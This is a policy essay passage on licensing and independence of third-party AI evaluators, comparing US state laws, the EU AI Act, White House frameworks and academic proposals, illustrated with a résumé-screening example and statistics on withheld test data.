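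A more modest safe harbour could protect a developer only against the risk that the authority tested, in the tested version and use, and only until the developer learned of a fault. It could also spare the developer punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, but still require it to compensate the people it harmed. The company in the self-driving example would get no protection after it noticed the safety problems. Some firms might decide that this smaller reward gave them too little reason to be tested. They would still face ordinary negligence law, under which a claimant could ask why they had avoided the test.

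## Who may act as an evaluator: licensing, independence and access

The main US and EU rules on outside evaluation of AI do not require evaluators to test products on withheld data. Most concern a developer's procedures, and some let developers assess themselves. Recent proposals are stricter about who may evaluate, what evaluators may see and when a result expires, but they contain little about who should keep the test data.

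### What the rules require

Illinois will require AI audits but does not license auditors. Under SB 315, which became law in July 2026, large developers of the most advanced AI will need an independent audit for catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues note that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but that the law names no agency to decide who qualifies. California plans to license evaluators under SB 813. A state agency will designate them, but nobody will be required to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

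Connecticut's voluntary pilot is closer to McGregor and Hostetler's idea because it covers AI systems in use, not just the largest models. The state can approve up to five evaluators to assess systems against risk standards it sets.

The EU's AI Act treats software for screening job applicants as high-risk. Before selling it, a vendor must complete a conformity assessment, which covers matters such as data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the vendor carries out this assessment itself and issues a supplier's declaration, much like the one G-Corp and N-Corp had before they hired auditors.

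Under the EU AI Act, outside assessors called notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. National authorities designate these bodies, which are not allowed to help design the products they assess or sell advice to the manufacturers. They can inspect a developer's training and test data, and must run their own tests if the developer's tests are inadequate. A notified body could use withheld data for its tests, but the Act doesn't require it to.

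The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of models with systemic risk must do adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave, but need not involve a third party. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or a search finds nobody suitable.

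Several large companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues criticise it for endorsing self-regulation, in which developers choose and pay for their own evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

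| Rule | Who approves the evaluator | What the evaluation covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No agency named | The developer's handling of catastrophic risks | Every year from 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | AI systems, against state standards | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, résumé software | Nobody, since the vendor assesses itself | The vendor's documents, procedures and tests | Before sale and after a substantial change |
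| EU AI Act, where a notified body is needed | National authorities | The same, with outside tests if necessary | Certificates for biometric systems last up to four years |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Nobody, though the code of practice calls for outside evaluators | Adversarial tests of the model | A continuing duty |
| White House accord | The company hires its own auditor | Standards for internal controls are still to come | Auditors by 31 December 2026, standards by 31 January 2027 |

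Auditing a company's procedures can reveal problems that testing its AI system can't. An auditor might find that managers ignored a failed safety test, or that an employee could copy a model's weights without anyone noticing. But a company could have excellent controls and still sell a biased product. An auditor could confirm that G-Corp tests its résumé software for fairness before every release, but buyers would still not know whether the software was fairer than N-Corp's.

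### Secret questions and secret rules

An evaluation authority needs to keep its test items secret, but it can publish its rules. When testing résumé-screening systems, for example, it could publish how it collects résumés, how it measures fairness and what score counts as a pass, and withhold only the résumés. Pupils taking school exams similarly know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions.

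The US government has kept its rules secret as well. A presidential order of June 2026 asks AI companies to share powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing these models by 1 August, but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). After a White House meeting with technology companies, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework would not cover open models.

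Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed an unpublished AI review framework to selected companies, largely excluding smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish it.

On 1 September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies for information about the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part. Explaining the lawsuit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knew what the framework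 contained.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework, and 28 were messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government's reasons included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential discussions.

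Some of this secrecy may be justified. The government took the trusted partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists. A detailed list of the hacking tasks a model must fail could also help an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for protecting audit criteria from gaming, though hiding only the test items would often achieve this. None of these reasons obviously applies to basic rules, such as which models the government reviews, who decides and what happens after a failure. But outsiders cannot judge how much of the seven pages is sensitive, and a court may have to decide.

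Secret rules also make favouritism easy. Suppose one vendor's error rates differ between men and women by three percentage points and another's by four. An evaluator that prefers the first vendor and has not published a limit could wait for both results, then set the limit at 3.5 points so that only the first vendor passes. If it had published the limit before the tests, it would have to falsify a score to favour a vendor, and a second team could detect that by repeating the test.

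Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing begins. The plan would state the question, the system's version and intended use, the people the system affects, and the methods. Evaluators would have to justify any later change. An authority could publish most of the plan without exposing any résumés.

### Tests without a pass mark

Many governments call for tests without stating what a system must do to pass. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have no developer of leading models, including the EU, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom. They found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification, but only six were in binding law. Ninety provided for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party, and some allowed either.

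Safety testing was the most common requirement or recommendation, appearing in 21 provisions. But the great majority of provisions named a kind of test without giving a benchmark, threshold or condition for failure. To comply with such a rule, a developer only has to run the test. If a résumé screener wrongly rejected 12% of suitable men and 17% of suitable women, the vendor could still truthfully report having tested it for fairness.

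A clear threshold can also be too high to be useful for most products. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would know what to look for, but they could not fail a résumé screener for bias under this threshold.

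Even a well-chosen pass mark has little effect if nobody can act on a failure. Eleven of the jurisdictions in the study have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and can't compel those companies to change anything. Its results may still influence a developer that wants to avoid harm or embarrassment.

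Governments can partly get around this through their own purchases. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI sets testing requirements for government suppliers, with another check after a major model update.

### Who would license evaluators, and on what terms

Three detailed proposals from 2026 would have somebody check the evaluators, but they differ in what the evaluators would examine. Brundage, McGregor and colleagues want audits of whole companies whose models are at most a year behind the best. Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators to assess one version of a system in one use, which is closer to what a buyer of résumé-screening software needs. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose tiered certificates, with higher tiers requiring evidence that a system does good as well as avoids harm.

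| Question | Brundage and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues | Papakonstantinou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the evaluators? | A non-profit overseer whose standards need government approval | A public or private licensing body that does no evaluations itself | Independent oversight, with its form left open |
| What do they examine? | The company, its models and its computers | One version of a system in one setting | Systems in use, including their benefits |
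| What may they see? | Model internals, training records, governance documents and staff | Whatever the agreed plan justifies | Largely evidence that developers already produce |
| Which conflicts matter? | Financial ties and recent jobs in the industry | Shares, advisory work and strong prior commitments | Any conflict of interest with the AI industry |
| What do they publish? | A standard report, edited to protect secrets | A statement of the scope, result and limits | A result that buyers can compare |
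| When does a result expire? | When an important assumption stops being true | When the version or use changes | No fixed term, but evaluation continues |

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for companies with advanced models. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. These grades would help readers interpret a clean report, because an auditor who mostly read the company's own documents might have missed a lot.

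The tiered certificates would be easier to introduce, but their lowest tier would offer less assurance. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would have an outsider verify evidence many responsible firms already have, such as test results and incident records. A vendor of résumé-screening software might earn this certificate without anyone running the software on unfamiliar résumés. The researchers also rated ten existing schemes and standards, and judged four strong on assurance, only one (the Swiss Digital Trust Label) strong as a signal to the market, and none strong on real-world impact. These are their own judgements, but they suggest that useful ratings are lacking for reasons other than a shortage of frameworks.

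Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators for particular kinds of work, so a licence to evaluate classroom AI tutors would not automatically cover testing a model's hacking ability. An evaluator would need qualified staff, written methods, controls on conflicts of interest and secure handling of data. For evaluators of résumé software, the licensing body could also require a lawyer or researcher who understands hiring discrimination. Some governments are borrowing this kind of accreditation from older fields. Schwab and colleagues report that the data protection commissioner in Dubai's financial free zone accredits AI certifiers, and that bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors.

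Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a developer that objected to an evaluator's request for information could propose an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would make the final decision. If important evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't obtain a pass by withholding records. The arbitrator's powers would have to extend to suppliers. Kalkar and colleagues cite a case in Michigan, where state auditors asked for data on an automated system used by the unemployment agency. The agency depended on an outside vendor for the data and could not provide it completely or on time. An employer that bought its résumé software would also depend on its vendor for data.

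The plan works less well when an evaluator has to hide something from the developer. Kalkar and colleagues would give the developer the full report and record, including confidential information, so that it could correct faults and dispute findings. For a test on withheld data, the full record would include the test items, and the authority would have to replace them after one evaluation. Such tests would need an exception to full disclosure. Kalkar and colleagues already propose panels of other licensed evaluators to settle disputes about findings, and such a panel could inspect the test items for the developer without passing them on.

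**Conflicts of interest.** The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions of December 2025, known as AEF-1, cover independence, access and transparency. Kalkar and colleagues adopt AEF-1's rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. They add a rule from US financial auditing that an evaluator should not sell advice to a company it evaluates. This second rule wouldn't cover what an evaluator buys from the company. Accenture, for example, is both an evaluator and a large customer of Anthropic.

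Brundage and colleagues would also impose waiting periods on people who move between AI companies and auditors. Otherwise, an evaluator might be lenient with a company that could soon hire them.

Kalkar and colleagues cite existing tensions between companies and evaluators over what outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI will be free to publish. They would require a public statement after every evaluation, with the result and its limitations, and the licensing body would receive the full report. A fixed format matters because a company that can edit the summary could leave out the failures. For résumé software, the statement should at least give the version tested, the type of job, the groups compared and the published pass mark.

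### Objections to licensing evaluators

There may not be enough people to license. According to Kalkar and colleagues, few people are qualified to evaluate AI systems, and many of them work for leading AI companies as staff or contractors. They suggest training programmes, certificates for individual evaluators and joint teams in which one organisation takes responsibility for the work. These measures take time. Illinois has until 2028, but the White House's deadline for the six companies to hire auditors is the end of December 2026.

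The shortage may be less serious in some areas. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate advanced AI like aircraft, points out that only a few companies can afford to build potentially dangerous models, so there are few to check. Résumé software has many more vendors, but a small team can run the same automated test on all of them. The hardest case is a specialised product with few vendors and no existing test, because somebody has to design an evaluation that may be used only a few times.

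A larger pool of evaluators would not help much if they all thought alike. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and employees of the leading developers. The two groups often move in the same circles and share ideas about which AI risks matter. Even evaluators with no financial conflict might then overlook a harm that nobody in those circles worries about.

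Kalkar and colleagues recommend teams with a wider range of experience. A test of accessibility, for example, should involve people with disabilities. But they acknowledge that shared beliefs are harder to identify and control than shareholdings, and call for more research. Waiting periods would loosen social ties but worsen the shortage by temporarily keeping out experienced people. Evaluators' shared beliefs have less effect on a fixed test with withheld data, because the scoring program gives the same result whoever runs it. They matter mainly when evaluators choose and revise the test.

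Competition can also make evaluators lenient, as it did with credit rating agencies. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A government clearinghouse could assign evaluators instead. Kalkar and colleagues would have the licensing body inspect evaluations chosen at random, high-stakes ones and those that attract credible complaints. An evaluator with serious or repeated faults would get no new work until the body had reviewed its licence.

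Some forensic laboratories test their staff with invented cases that look like ordinary work, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. The licensing body could also check evaluators this way, by sending five of them the same résumé-screening program, with a known bias against women, under an invented company's name. Each evaluator would estimate the gap between the program's error rates for men and women. If each used 1,000 résumés from men and 1,000 from women, and the error rates were around 20%, the highest and lowest estimates would differ by more than about seven percentage points by chance only one time in 20. If one evaluator's estimate were much lower than the others, the licensing body would have reason to ask why. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also call for periodic reviews of whether certifiers reach consistent results.

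Fast-changing products are a problem even for honest evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. At that rate, a company would release about six models between annual audits in Illinois, and three between the twice-yearly assessments the FRONTIER Act would require. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals and review new models when they appear. Software would monitor the fastest changes, and a finding would lapse automatically once one of its important assumptions no longer held.

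This is a better rule than a fixed expiry date, but somebody has to decide which changes matter. Replacing the language model inside a résumé screener should end its certificate, but changing the colour scheme should not. The authority could publish 1,000 practice résumés and have the vendor run the old and new versions on them. If more than, say, ten decisions changed, the new version would need a new test. This check would not use up any secret data. A dishonest vendor could make the new version match the old one on the practice résumés, so the authority would also have to re-test some versions that appeared unchanged.

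### One public authority or several licensed evaluators

*Certified Safe* proposes a single public regulator, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs. A developer would need permission to train any model that used more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. The developer could release the model only after the regulator had checked the results.

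This would avoid tests without a pass mark, because the regulator would have to state its requirements before the final experiments. But the developer would know every experiment in advance. That matters little for an aircraft wing or a car in a crash test, but for a language model the regulator would have to add its own secret test items.

The proposal cites the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the aircraft but delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. A public regulator can therefore come to depend on the companies it regulates if they have most of the expertise, and the same could easily happen with AI.

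For a test on withheld data, a single authority has a clear statistical advantage over several evaluators that split the data. If a résumé product must be 90% accurate but is actually 89% accurate, it would pass a test of 10,000 résumés by luck less than once in 1,000 attempts. If five licensed evaluators held 2,000 résumés each, the product would have about an 8% chance of passing at any one of them, and a vendor that tried all five would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once. Even if all the evaluators were honest, the vendor would advertise the pass and not mention the failures.

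Publishing every result or letting each version be tested only once would reduce this problem. But the evaluators would still have smaller test sets and less precise scores than one authority with all the data. Buyers also couldn't compare products tested by different evaluators if those evaluators used different measures of fairness.

A single authority has other weaknesses. If someone leaked its test set, the whole market would have no reliable test until the authority collected another. If it chose a bad measure of fairness, vendors would have no alternative. A government could also use its power over approvals to reward friendly companies. Allen accuses the Trump administration of retaliating against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could sit outside government, partly to protect it from political changes and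 salary limits. Their example is ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering degrees.

The two arrangements can be combined. One body could hold all 10,000 résumés and decide how often vendors may be tested, while several licensed evaluators, assigned to products by lottery, ran the tests and examined the results. This would keep the precision of a single large test set without giving one organisation control of the whole process. In the United States, NIST could hold the résumés, since its new programme for testing AI models already accepts data from outside organisations. A separate body should license the evaluators, because Kalkar and colleagues are right that an evaluator has a conflict of interest when it judges other evaluators.

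This arrangement would cost more to run than one authority. Kalkar and colleagues' full system also includes a fund administrator, an arbitrator, dispute panels, certifiers of individual evaluators and institutions to validate methods, most of which don't exist yet. That may be reasonable for a whole industry but excessive for résumé software with 50 vendors. A small market could start with one organization holding the test data, two or three evaluators and an existing accreditation body, and add the rest if disputes became common.

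Several independent evaluators are most useful when nobody knows exactly what to test for. If two teams work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous fault in a new model, the chance that at least one will find it is 84%. Two teams that trained at the same laboratory and share its ideas about risk would probably miss many of the same faults, so hiring the second would add much less.
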